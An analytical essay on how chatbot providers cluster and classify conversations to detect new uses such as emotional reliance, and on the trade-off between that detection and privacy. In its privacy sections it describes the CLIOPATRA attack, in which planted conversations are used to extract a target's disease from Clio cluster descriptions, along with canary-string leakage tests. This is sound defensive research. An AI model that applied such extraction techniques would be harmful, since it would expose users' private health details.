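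Classifiers make mistakes too, and when a use is rare, the mistakes can outnumber the real cases. Suppose this one wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary conversations, or about 1,250 in each sample. If the real cases then rise 60%, from about 250 to 400, the total flagged rises only 10%, from about 1,500 to 1,650. Someone has to check some of the flagged conversations, or at least test the classifier's question on public ones.

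Even a correct count doesn't show whether more people want company or the same people want it more often. This difference is important for emotional reliance. A random sample of conversations can't easily reveal it, because in a large service the sample will rarely include the same person twice. The provider would have to sample accounts and count each one's conversations.

The type of person using the system can also change. Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *It's About Time*, studied 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot and found that programming became less prominent between January and September 2025, while society, culture and history became more so. They suggest that existing users had broadened their habits and that less technical people had joined. Following only the accounts opened in a given month would help separate these explanations.

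The most informative breakdown may be by model version. For METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic chose a sampling period that included a model release, which allowed a comparison of how people used Anthropic's coding tool before and after. A provider could do the same for companionship. If companionship's share of conversations jumped within days of an update, and no advertising campaign or new feature arrived in the same week, the new model's manner would be an obvious possible cause. Users' reliance on the model would take longer to develop.

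The language of conversations can also help reveal new uses. Tamkin and colleagues compared each language's share of a cluster with its share of the whole sample, and found that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to discuss elderly care. The type of device also seems worth tracking. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) analysed over 500,000 conversations from January 2026. They found that questions about emotional wellbeing became more common in the evening and at night, and that personal health questions were more common on phones than on desktop computers. A companionship cluster that grew only on phones after 10pm would deserve attention sooner than one that grew evenly across devices and times of day.

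Providers already track some tasks' shares of traffic over time. In its March Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of traffic on Claude's website in November to 19% in February. Nearly all of the tasks in the February sample had appeared in an earlier one, so most of this change came from traffic spreading across known tasks.

### Uses too rare to form a cluster

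New uses start small, and clustering is worst at finding small groups. Suppose a new use accounts for one in 5,000 conversations, and the provider discards any cluster with fewer than, say, 50 conversations. The expected number of conversations involving that use is the sample size divided by 5,000, and the Poisson distribution gives the chance of reaching 50.

| Conversations sampled | Expected number from this use | Chance of at least 50 |
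|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20 | Less than one in a million |
| 250,000 | 50 | About 52% |
| 500,000 | 100 | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | Practically certain |

Anthropic gave each of its outside research teams a sample of about 250,000 conversations. Under these assumptions, a sample of that size gives a roughly even chance of finding the use. Increasing the sample from 100,000 to a million conversations lowers the smallest detectable share from about 0.05% to 0.005%. If the use's share doubles every month, researchers could detect it more than three months earlier with the larger sample. The larger run would cost about $490 at 2024 prices, so cost is not the main obstacle.

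The minimum is there to protect privacy, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum number of users substantially in future studies. If the minimum in this example rose to 500, even a million conversations would be too few. Anthropic's safety team doesn't apply a minimum when it runs Clio to find people who break the rules, so it could in principle see smaller groups than the researchers can.

Having enough conversations is also no help if k-means puts them in a larger group. Merging two groups of n₁ and n₂ conversations, whose centres are a distance *d* apart, raises the total that k-means tries to minimise by:

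n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) × *d*²

Suppose the 200 conversations with people who want company lie near a group of 1,800 that ask for practical advice after a bereavement, and the centres of the two groups are a distance *d* apart. Merging the groups adds 180*d*² to the total. Suppose also that 5,000 conversations about spreadsheets form two equal halves whose centres are only *d*/2 apart. Merging those halves adds 1,250 × (*d*/2)², or about 313*d*². If *k* allows only one of these splits, splitting the spreadsheet conversations gives the smaller total. The new use is then merged into a group with a name like "Give advice after a bereavement", even though it differs more from the advice conversations than the two kinds of spreadsheet question differ from each other.

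A larger *k* makes a rare use more likely to get its own group. In the cost estimate for Clio, 100,000 conversations form 1,000 groups of about 100 each. If an analyst kept 1,000 groups for a million conversations, the average group would contain 1,000 conversations, and a use with only 200 would have a poor chance of getting its own group. Its chances would be much better with 10,000 groups, but there would be ten times as many descriptions to look through.

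Anthropic acknowledges both problems. Its guidance says that a single cluster can contain several small topics, and that Anthropic merges clusters too small to publish, so some published clusters combine unrelated activities.

Another solution is to narrow the sample first, as Anthropic did before the election. If 2% of a million conversations are about feelings or relationships, clustering only those 20,000 raises the 200 conversations from 0.02% of the sample to 1%. But the analyst must already suspect where the new use is. An analyst who looked only at emotional conversations would not have found the search-engine spam.

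Conversations that fit no cluster are also worth examining. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) used k-means on 202,590 conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The researchers made 500 groups per country and merged them into between 36 and 53 topics, one of which was emotional struggles and self-worth. They excluded from the topic analysis the 5–9% of conversations that fitted no topic, which were typically very short, off-topic or in a mixture of languages. That was reasonable for a study of health advice, but someone looking for new uses should probably start with those conversations.

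### What the conversations leave out

Clio can't detect that the widower has stopped going to his chess club if he never mentions it. Costa-Gomes and colleagues state the same limitation for their health study, which covers what people asked but not what happened to them afterwards.

Slow changes are even harder to see. The widower's probate letters belong in one cluster, his questions about cooking for one in another, and his evening chats in a third. Because Clio groups conversations rather than people, it would not show that he has moved from the first cluster to the last and now talks to Claude every day. A sample would rarely catch the change either. If it includes one conversation in 1,000 and he has 300 in a year, there is a 74% chance that it includes none of his and only about a 4% chance that it includes two or more. Anthropic says that each outside study draws its own random sample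 and that it has not supported research that follows users over time.

That is partly a choice made to protect privacy. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analyses conversations with Bing Copilot, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, over time, but reports results only for groups of more than 200 users. A provider could similarly report how many people went from asking practical questions to talking with a chatbot every night for company, without publishing anything about any individual.

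These studies leave out much of Claude's traffic. Clio's published results in 2024 covered only individual accounts, and the outside studies in 2026 also excluded business customers and companies that build their own products on Claude. If one of those products is a companion app, its users may rely heavily on Claude without appearing in any of these clusters. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) shows that business use can be studied, because Microsoft analysed 105,000 conversations from its corporate customers without any person reading them. Some customers' contracts may still forbid such analysis.

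Finally, an analyst has to recognise which of thousands of descriptions matter. Tamkin and colleagues presented three of the smaller clusters as particularly interesting: dream interpretation, role-play as a Dungeon Master, and traffic modelling. Companionship was not among them. They may still have noticed it, but an analyst could easily scroll past "Have friendly evening conversations" while looking for something that sounds dangerous.

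Cluster names can also be too alarming. Anthropic's instructions encourage the model to describe harmful behaviour explicitly, and Anthropic warns in its guidance that the model may label mere agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". The analyst's question can also distort the results. If an analyst asks how each user depends on the chatbot and doesn't allow "none" as an answer, the model will find some dependence even in a request for a lasagne recipe. The outside teams tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, where they could check the answers against the conversations. According to Anthropic, some questions that worked there still produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's users, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

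### Systems at other companies

Other large providers publish analyses of their users' conversations, but most sort them into categories that someone wrote in advance. (They may run other systems privately.)

| System | How it sorts conversations | Whose conversations | Can an unexpected use form its own group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Insights (Clio) | k-means clusters that a model names | Individual Claude accounts, in the published outside studies | Yes, if it is large enough |
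| OpenAI Signals | Fixed labels | Individual ChatGPT accounts | No |
| Microsoft's Copilot usage report | About 300 fixed pairs of topic and intent | Individual Copilot accounts | No |
| Microsoft's Copilot health study | 12 fixed intents, then clusters within them | Health conversations from individual accounts | Only within health |
| Google's Recorder analysis | Fixed topics | Recordings from users who opted in | No |
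| Google's Urania | Clusters with a mathematical privacy guarantee | Public chat collections, for research | In principle |

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) is the longest series published by any of the three large chatbot providers discussed here. It covers July 2024 to September 2026, so it is useful for checking whether a known category is growing. Its "expressing" label covers messages in which users share views or feelings without asking for anything. That might include both the widower's messages and someone's opinion of a film, so an analyst could not tell from a rise in that label which had become more common.

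OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* says that the data up to December 2025 came from 100,000 conversations a month and left out users who said they were under 18, people who had opted out of training, and deleted conversations. These exclusions matter too, since teenagers are one of the groups one would most want to monitor for emotional reliance.

Microsoft's usage report, by Costa-Gomes and colleagues, has a similar problem with labels. It groups emotional support with brainstorming under "Getting Feedback or Advice", and undirected chat with games under "Entertainment". The widower's conversations could be placed in either category. The report also ranks categories by popularity, so a use could double without rising in the ranking if the categories above it were much larger.

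The Copilot health study usefully combines fixed categories with clustering. A model first assigns each conversation to one of a fixed set of intents, such as emotional wellbeing, and another step groups the conversation summaries within each intent. Support for current emotional challenges made up 12.2% of the emotional wellbeing conversations. The fixed intents make it easier to compare one month with the next, and the clusters can still reveal unexpected uses within each intent. However, the sample might exclude people who want company and never mention health.

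Google has put more emphasis on formal privacy guarantees. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a system for Recorder, a voice-recording app on Google's Pixel phones. A model sorts transcripts into topics inside a secure part of a server that Google's staff can't inspect, and the system releases only the totals, after adding random noise. According to slides published in June 2026 (USENIX, 2026), Google's production system can handle around 100,000 inputs per batch. A use that accounts for 0.02% of inputs would appear about 20 times in a batch of that size.

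Unlike that system, *Urania* (2025), also built by Google's researchers, clusters conversations. It groups them with k-means and describes each group using only keywords that several conversations share. *A DP Framework for Gaining Insights into AI Chatbot Use* (Pravilov, 2026) reports that Urania extracted meaningful patterns when Google compared it with a pipeline modelled on Clio. Like the Recorder system and OpenAI's Signals, Urania relies on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change a published result. OpenAI explains that the noise added for differential privacy also keeps a small group of people from meaningfully changing the results. That protects users, but it may also hide a new use that only a handful of people have adopted.

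## How well clustering protects privacy

Clustering lets analysts avoid reading private conversations, but the cluster descriptions come from those conversations and could reveal something about the people who wrote them. A provider can reduce this risk with practical safeguards, as Anthropic does with Clio, or limit it mathematically with differential privacy. Both approaches make small groups harder to see, which can delay the discovery of a new use.

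### Clio's safeguards

Tamkin and colleagues built four safeguards into Clio: summaries that omit private details, a minimum cluster size, cluster descriptions that also omit private details, and an automated audit. Because the minimum applies to accounts as well as conversations, the widower's chats can't form a cluster by themselves, however many he has. In the audit, a model grades each description from 1 (identifies someone) to 5 (entirely general), and Clio removes those graded 1 or 2.

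The definition of private information is broad enough that a description pointing to a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees should also fail the privacy check. Tamkin and colleagues tested the safeguards on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final clusters. This is good evidence about ordinary use, but nobody in the test was trying to make Clio leak private information.

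Anthropic's safety team uses a version of Clio without the minimum cluster size or the automated audit, and staff can trace its results to individual accounts. According to Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, only a small number of authorised staff can see these results. Anthropic doesn't ban anyone automatically because of a cluster. Still, the privacy of the safety version depends on the company enforcing its access rules.

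### Tests of the safeguards

In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted recognisable strings, such as invented email addresses, in 3,000 synthetic conversations and checked whether they appeared in the cluster descriptions. When the descriptions quoted example conversations, 50 of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings leaked at least one. Mehta then required at least 25 conversations per cluster and added a filter that deletes anything resembling an email address, a phone number or another planted string. No planted strings leaked after these changes, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

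The first result is unsurprising because descriptions that quote people will also quote their email addresses, but Clio's descriptions aren't supposed to quote anyone. The second is less reassuring than it looks because the filter was set up to recognise strings like the planted ones, and Mehta didn't test the two defences separately. Mehta acknowledges that such a filter also misses people whom a description identifies without a name or number, such as "a retired bus driver in Leeds who lost his wife in March".

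In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested Clio against a deliberate attack. Their attacker is an outsider who knows a few facts about a target, can add their own conversations to the data, and reads the resulting clusters. They ran the attack on a local copy of Clio, not on Anthropic's live system. They used 100 synthetic medical chats as targets and mixed them one at a time with real conversations from the public WildChat collection. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one or more symptoms, and tried to learn the disease.

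| Models running the copy | Public conversations | Symptoms known | Chats from which the attack extracted a disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1,000 | 1 | 65% |
| Claude | 1,000 | 1 | 17% |
| Claude | 1,000 | 5 | 26% |
| Claude | 10,000 | 5 | 8% |
| Claude | 100,000 | 5 | 2% |

When the attack produced an answer, it was right nearly 100% of the time. A model that guessed from the age, gender and one symptom was right for 22% of the chats, compared with 17% for the attack, but an attacker couldn't tell which of the model's guesses were right.

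The 65% figure comes from models that Anthropic didn't design Clio's instructions for, so the Claude rows are more relevant to the real system. In those rows, the risk also falls steeply as the sample grows, and Anthropic's outside studies used samples of about 250,000. The tests also included the target's chat in every sample. If a provider samples one conversation in 1,000 and the attack works on 2% of those, the attack would extract the disease from a particular conversation about once in 50,000 attempts, and less often if sampling also removed some of the attacker's own conversations. Annamalai and colleagues reply to this kind of reasoning that privacy has to hold for every user, including unusual ones, and that even a few definite leaks are a serious breach.

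The test of the automated audit is more worrying. The audit received 163 cluster descriptions from which the attack had extracted a disease, flagged none of them, and gave more than half the top grade of 5. The auditing model's explanation was that the descriptions contained no names or places and that age, gender and symptoms were general information. But someone who already knows a neighbour's age, gender and symptoms could recognise the neighbour from such a description.

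The first safeguard was also unreliable, since Claude's summaries kept the disease for 49 of the 100 chats and the age for 22. A researcher studying health questions needs to know what they are about, so keeping the disease isn't necessarily a mistake. It becomes a problem when the summary also keeps enough other details to connect the disease to someone.

### Anthropic's response and the outside audit

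Annamalai and colleagues reported the weakness to Anthropic. The company acknowledged the general risk, commented on how feasible such an attack would be, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter limits on access to Clio.

In August 2026, Anthropic published the first results of a pilot that gave outside researchers more access by letting teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies of Claude conversations. The teams saw only clusters and counts that Anthropic's staff had reviewed by hand, not the conversations themselves. They were free to publish findings that the company might dislike. The Stanford team found that people delegated consequential tasks to Claude in over half of the conversations, although earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. So data with these protections can still reveal unexpected uses, at least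 common ones.

Anthropic also gave the clusters to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify someone. They identified no one, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project because the cluster's description included distinctive features of the tool. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation, since the link pointed to no person or organisation, but it plans to increase minimum cluster sizes as a result. The finding suggests that distinctive details can survive all four safeguards and a human review.

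Anthropic judged that an attack using planted conversations would be possible but impractical. The company publishes the sampling period only after a study, so an attacker would not know when to act or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in random sampling and pass both automated and human review.

Annamalai and colleagues object that this assumes too weak an adversary. The outside researchers know a study's design in advance, and their acquaintances might too, but Anthropic did not consider that such a person might plant conversations. Clio's protection would then depend mainly on how hard it is to insert a very large number of conversations, possibly millions. They cite Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse as evidence that malicious actors routinely do this.

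The audit and the attack tested different things. The Imperial team received finished clusters, so it could not try an attack that begins before the sample is drawn. Its result is good evidence that a reader of the published data can't easily find a particular user, but it says little about planted conversations. Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by letting auditors create a fictional target on the live service and try to extract that target's secret from a real study. (Neither side is entirely disinterested. Anthropic commissioned the audit, and Kairouz, one of the attack's three authors, also helped develop Urania, Google's alternative to Clio.)

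### What differential privacy guarantees

A test can only show that certain attacks failed. Differential privacy sets a limit that holds against every attack on the published results, including ones nobody has thought of. Suppose *M* is a program that publishes results about a set of conversations *x*, and *x*′ is the same set with one conversation added or removed. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every possible set of results *E*:

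Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ

Epsilon (ε) controls how much one conversation can change the probability of any result, and a smaller ε means more privacy. Delta (δ) is a small additional change allowed in that probability, usually far below one in a thousand. Programs achieve differential privacy by adding random noise to their results.

Suppose a study has a 1% chance of publishing a cluster about widowers in Leeds if one widower's conversation is left out. Ignoring δ, differential privacy guarantees that including the conversation raises that chance to at most 1.1% if ε is 0.1, and to at most 2.7% if ε is 1. If ε is 5, the guarantee allows the chance to rise to over 99%, though the real effect may be much smaller.

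### What Urania's guarantee costs

*Urania* applies this idea to clustering. It adds noise when choosing the cluster centres and when counting the conversations in each cluster, and it skips clusters whose noisy count is too low. For each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes the description using only the most common keywords. That second model receives no conversations or summaries, so it has no private details to repeat.

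Google's researchers ran Urania on a public collection of chats and measured how many of an unprotected system's topics Urania also found. Each total ε below is the sum of the ε used by the steps that add noise.

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Topics found |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 91% |
| Very low | 17 | 72% |
| Low | 14 | 46% |
| Medium | 8 | 27% |
| High | 5 | 8% |

Even Urania's "high" privacy setting has an ε of 5, which is a weak worst-case privacy guarantee, and it loses nearly all the topics. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest setting to about 300 at the strictest. From the loosest setting to the next loosest, the number of clusters fell by only 11%, but topic coverage fell by 36%. Certain kinds of conversation may therefore disappear first, and the researchers could not tell which.

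The descriptions also became vaguer. One user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The unprotected system put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A model that compared the two sets of descriptions rated Urania's better 62–70% of the time. However, the researchers suspect that people would notice the missing detail, and an analyst checking whether people use the assistant for companionship certainly would.

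Even a weak guarantee can help in practice. Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on a version of Urania with an ε of 25. The attack gave the right answer only 15–51% of the time, depending on the models, because the noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the description. With an ε of 50, its accuracy rose to between 58% and 100%.

Urania's guarantee also applies to each conversation separately rather than to each person. For someone with 300 conversations in the data, the limit on what they can reveal together uses 300 times the ε, which is effectively no guarantee. People who rely on a chatbot for company tend to have many conversations, so the guarantee is weakest for the users whose privacy matters most here.

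### Why strong protection delays detection

A new use begins with a small group, and a small group is what these methods have to hide. The rule that Urania can use to choose its keywords makes the cost easy to calculate. A keyword is safe to release only if its noisy count exceeds a threshold τ:

τ = (1/ε′) × ln[(e^ε′ + 2δ′ − 1) / ((e^ε′ + 1) × δ′)], rounded up

If each conversation can contribute five keywords, ε′ and δ′ are a fifth of the ε and δ available for this step. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the threshold is 55, so a keyword like "companionship" needs to appear in about 55 conversations to have an even chance of release. With ε = 0.1, the threshold is 426. If the number of conversations with the keyword doubles every month, the stricter setting delays discovery of the use by about three months.

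Minimum cluster sizes have the same effect. Mehta recommends higher minimums for sensitive subjects such as mental health. This is sensible for privacy, but it would delay the discovery of emotional reliance more than the discovery of a new way to write spreadsheets.

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) offers another way to recover rare categories. Analysts write their questions in advance, and a model uses general knowledge to suggest categories that may be too rare to pass the privacy threshold. In tests on WildChat, SHIP answered 53–63% of factual questions correctly, compared with 6–7% for Urania. The comparison favours SHIP because it was built to answer questions chosen in advance, while Urania was built for open exploration. SHIP should help with rare uses that someone can imagine, but Chen and colleagues leave the discovery of unanticipated patterns to future work. SHIP also failed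 to recover long sequences of topics within a conversation, so it might miss one that drifts from probate letters to cooking to companionship.

Once someone has noticed a use, however, they can measure it privately with little loss of accuracy. In the earlier example, the number of sampled conversations with people who mainly want company rose from 250 to 400. With ε = 1 for each count, the noise would typically change each number by only one or two. Even with ε = 0.1, the typical error would be about 14, and the rise would still be obvious. If the analyst counts accounts instead of conversations, each user changes the count by at most one, so the guarantee for that count covers all of a user's conversations. Privacy therefore conflicts with early detection mainly when analysts are still trying to find the use.

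### Group privacy and consent

Differential privacy does not protect groups from what a study discovers about them. Suppose a study finds that recently bereaved people will readily pay for longer conversations with a chatbot. The finding would be the same without any one widower's data, so publishing it is consistent with differential privacy, but a company could still use it to sell him a subscription.

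Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that aggregated data might reveal sensitive information about a community. Anthropic treats patterns among large groups as legitimate research findings and objects only when a group is small enough to expose its members, such as one local religious congregation. The acceptable size depends on the subject, because narrowing a cluster to 20 people matters less if they like swimming than if they want to leave their partners. This is a reasonable rule for deciding what to publish, since a stricter one would forbid most research on how people use AI, but it doesn't restrict what the provider does with the findings. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio can also help improve Anthropic's products. If lonely people use a product every night, its provider could count a feature that makes it harder to stop as an improvement.

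The studies differ in what users agreed to or were told. Tamkin and colleagues say that their analysis complies with Anthropic's terms and privacy policy, but accept that some users may find it invasive. For METR's study of the coding tool, Anthropic sampled only consumers who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models. Anthropic describes no such condition for the two studies of its website, although those were more likely to include conversations about feelings. Anthropic gives more specific notice to people who take part in its interview studies, telling them that it may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude.

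Mehta recommends letting users opt out of such analysis, and warns that people in a mental health crisis may avoid asking for help if they fear their questions could appear in published data. An opt-out would respect their wishes, but if people with the most private problems were the most likely to use it, the analyst might underestimate how common emotional reliance is. That would be harmful, though probably less so than frightening people away from help.

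### Two levels of access

A provider can let a small internal team see small clusters early and give everyone else only large, well-protected ones. Anthropic already does roughly this. The CLIOPATRA attack only works if the attacker can read the clusters, so keeping the small ones inside the company removes much of the risk from outsiders.

Clustering doesn't remove the danger from insiders, and the version Anthropic uses for safety is a poor model for studying emotional reliance. Anthropic can trace those results to accounts so that it can act against people who break the rules, but a widower who talks to Claude for company has broken none. A team looking for new uses needs to know that 30 people talk to Claude every night for company, but not who they are. It could work without a minimum cluster size and without access to accounts. After finding such a group, the team could measure the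 use in a larger sample and publish the count with differential privacy.

Users would still have to trust the provider to keep these levels separate. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to reduce that need, using secure hardware of the kind that protects Recorder transcripts. A phone encrypts the data before sending it, and only approved programs running in that hardware can obtain the key. A public log lets outsiders check what those programs are and whether they apply differential privacy before releasing results. The hardware doesn't yet prevent indirect leaks, for example through the timing of computations. A company with this system could not secretly look up its lonely users, but its staff also could not examine a small, worrying cluster, because the system would never show it to them.

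Two levels of access therefore resolve the conflict only if people trust the provider, and outsiders still depend on what it chooses to look for. Stanford's researchers could ask their own questions, but they could not see groups below the minimum size. If the internal team saw a small companionship cluster and ignored it, nobody outside would know. A provider could reduce this problem by giving an independent auditor the same view as the internal team, without account links. The auditor could then report publicly whether the company had followed up on small clusters that looked harmful.

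## Measuring emotional reliance in provider data

Once a use has a name, a provider can have a classifier label millions of conversations and count how many involve it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures for emotional use ranging from 0.03% to about 6%. Much of that range comes from differences in what the companies counted and what they divided it by.

### Checking a classifier against human labels

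The usual way to check a classifier is to have people label some of the same conversations. For Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), three raters labelled 11 conversations, settled their disagreements, and then labelled 100 independently. The study's appendix (2025) reports that the raters and the classifier agreed 84.3% of the time on what type of emotional conversation, if any, each one was, and 93.9% of the time on whether the user just wanted a piece of writing.

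That is reasonable for common categories, but 100 conversations are too few to measure how well a classifier handles rare ones. Even if the raters had found no false alarms in 100 ordinary conversations, the actual false alarm rate could still be about 3%, which is as large as the share of conversations that Anthropic classed as emotional.

If the error rates are known, an analyst can correct the count:

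true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

Recall is the share of real cases that the classifier finds, and the false alarm rate is the share of ordinary conversations that it wrongly flags. Suppose a classifier flags 0.15% of conversations and has a recall of 80%. If the false alarm rate is 0.05%, the true share of cases is about 0.13%. If it is 0.10%, the true share is about 0.06%. An error of 0.05 percentage points, which would be too small to notice in most applications, halves the estimate. To be confident that the false alarm rate is below 0.05%, raters would have to check about 6,000 ordinary conversations and find no false alarms.

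Checking only flagged conversations takes much less work. If raters read 200 of them and 80 are real cases, the classifier's precision is 40%, and the analyst can reduce the count of flagged conversations to 40% of its original value. This check doesn't measure how many cases the classifier missed. In its October 2025 figures on sensitive conversations, OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of rare cases.

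Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, they agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. Deciding whether someone is too attached to a chatbot is probably no easier.

The checks also have to respect privacy, so people can read only some conversations. Anthropic's raters used conversations that users had agreed to share, for instance by sending feedback or reporting a bug. People who report bugs may not have much in common with people who talk to Claude because they are lonely.

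### OpenAI's study of heavy voice users

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) is the most detailed study of emotional use on a general-purpose chatbot. It concentrates on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Beginning in late 2024, the researchers added the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages on a given day to a group of "power users" and kept following them. They compared this group with a random sample of other voice users.

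The researchers used 25 classifiers to look for emotional cues in the transcripts. Five broad classifiers checked whether a conversation suggested loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem or dependence. If one of these flagged a conversation, more specific classifiers checked for cues such as the user seeking support or ChatGPT calling the user by a pet name. The researchers tested each classifier on a small set of internal examples, and they present the results as descriptive statistics that may be wrong about individual conversations.

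Published descriptions of the study give three different sizes. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) refers to "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions". In an earlier version of the paper by Phang and colleagues, the abstract reports over 4 million conversations, but the body reports over 3 million conversations and roughly 36 million classifications. The later version reports over 3 million conversations in both places.

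The 40 million is most likely the number of classifications, rounded up from 36 million. That would be about 12 for each of 3 million conversations, which is plausible if every conversation goes through the five broad classifiers and some go through many of the others. The 4 million looks like a mistake that the researchers later corrected, so the best figure is a little over 3 million conversations.

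For most of the classifiers, most power users had fewer than 1% of their conversations flagged, or none. The cues that the classifiers detected were concentrated in the top tenth of the roughly 6,000 power users who mainly spoke English. A few of these people triggered some classifiers in more than half of their conversations. ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users at the time, so an average across all of them would have hidden this group.

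Phang and colleagues also surveyed users in November 2024 and received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users. The two groups answered similarly. Only a minority of either group considered ChatGPT a friend, though power users were slightly more likely to do so. They were also slightly more likely to expect to be upset if its voice or personality changed.

The survey probably understates the difference between the groups. People chose whether to answer, and the survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones. Someone who talked to ChatGPT on a phone every night but never opened the website would not have seen the survey.

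The survey was more useful as a check on the classifiers. For around 400 people, the researchers had both survey answers and enough English conversations to analyse. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend more often triggered both the broad classifiers and specific ones, such as seeking support. This is some evidence that the classifiers detect how people see the chatbot, which agreement between raters alone can't show.

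The study can't say how common emotional reliance is among ChatGPT users in general. The researchers chose power users by how much they talked, because they expected emotional use to go with heavy use. Someone who depends on a single short conversation every evening would not qualify, and someone who only types would not be in either group. In a separate comparison of 398,707 conversations, most cues appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. (The randomised trial paired with this study found no clear sign that voice itself causes this, so people who want emotional conversations may simply choose voice.)

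### How common emotional use is

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) measured ordinary use of ChatGPT up to July 2025. A model assigned each message to one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages as context. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages. Users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day, so that share is nearly 50 million a day.

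A message's topic doesn't always show why someone sent it. Suppose a lonely man asks for a stew recipe because he wants someone to talk to while he cooks. His message would probably be classified under cooking, while a happily married woman's question about how to word an anniversary card may be counted under relationships. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a study of 1.5 million conversations, also sorted messages by intent. It classified 11% as "expressing", a category that includes personal reflection and play. That is nearly six times the share it classified under the topic of relationships and personal reflection.

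The labels may not be very reliable. A critical commentary, also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, objects that the researchers validated their classifiers on only 149 public conversations and that the human annotators often disagreed with each other.

Anthropic's 2025 study used 4,459,238 randomly chosen Claude conversations from two weeks in April. Anthropic removed requests for written content, such as stories and blog posts, then looked for conversations in which the user wanted relationship advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, or romantic or sexual role-play. These made up 2.9% of all conversations, with companionship and role-play together under 0.5%. Anthropic also noticed that longer coaching and counselling conversations sometimes turned into companionship, although the user hadn't come for that.

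Anthropic says its results align with OpenAI's finding that emotional use is rare. They do, loosely, but 2.9% of Claude conversations and 1.9% of ChatGPT messages measure different things, so the two figures are close partly by coincidence.

Neither number measures reliance. OpenAI's October 2025 estimate comes closer because it covers signs of heightened attachment, which it put at 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users by then, so 0.15% is at least 1.2 million people.

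If the two percentages describe the same people, each attached user sends about five flagged messages a week, a fifth of the roughly 25 messages of all kinds that the average user sends. So either these people use ChatGPT very lightly, which seems unlikely, or most of their messages show no sign of attachment.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found that about 6% of users' conversations sought personal guidance. This does not show that emotional use has doubled from the 2.9% of 2025, because the new category covers any question about what the user should do in their personal life. Health, careers and money made up 64% of the category. Relationships made up 12%, or about 0.7% of the conversations analysed.

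Anthropic also filtered the million conversations for unique users, which left about 639,000. This makes sense for a study of what people ask about, because it keeps a few heavy users from dominating the sample, but it would be a poor choice for a study of reliance. It removes the repeated use that distinguishes someone who depends on Claude from someone who asked it one question.

### People, conversations and messages

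Suppose a small chatbot has 1,000 users in a given week, and ten of them rely on it emotionally. Each of the ten has 20 conversations of 30 messages, and half the messages are emotional. The other 990 each have five conversations of four messages. Of these 990, 100 have one conversation that is emotional throughout.

| | People with an emotional conversation | Emotional conversations | Emotional messages |
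|---|---|---|---|
| The ten who rely on it | 10 | 200 | 3,000 |
| Everyone else | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Share of the chatbot's total | 11% of people | 5.8% of conversations | 13% of messages |
| Portion due to the ten | 9% | 67% | 88% |

Only 1% of users rely on the chatbot, and they send 88% of the emotional messages. The provider could truthfully publish 11%, 5.8% or 13% as the extent of emotional use, but none of these figures measures how many people rely on the chatbot.

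The choice matters even more for detecting change. If another ten people begin to rely on the chatbot in the same way, the emotional share of messages rises from 13% to about 20%. It rises to about the same level if nobody new does so but the original ten send twice as many messages. An analyst watching only messages couldn't tell whether a problem was spreading or getting worse for the same few people. The share of people with any emotional conversation barely helps, since it would be 12% in the first case and 11% in the second.

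A better measure would be the share of users who have at least ten emotional conversations a week. It would rise from 1% to 2% if ten more people came to rely on the chatbot, but stay at 1% if the original ten talked more. The threshold is arbitrary, so a provider should publish results for several, such as the share of users who have emotional conversations on at least one, three and six days a week.

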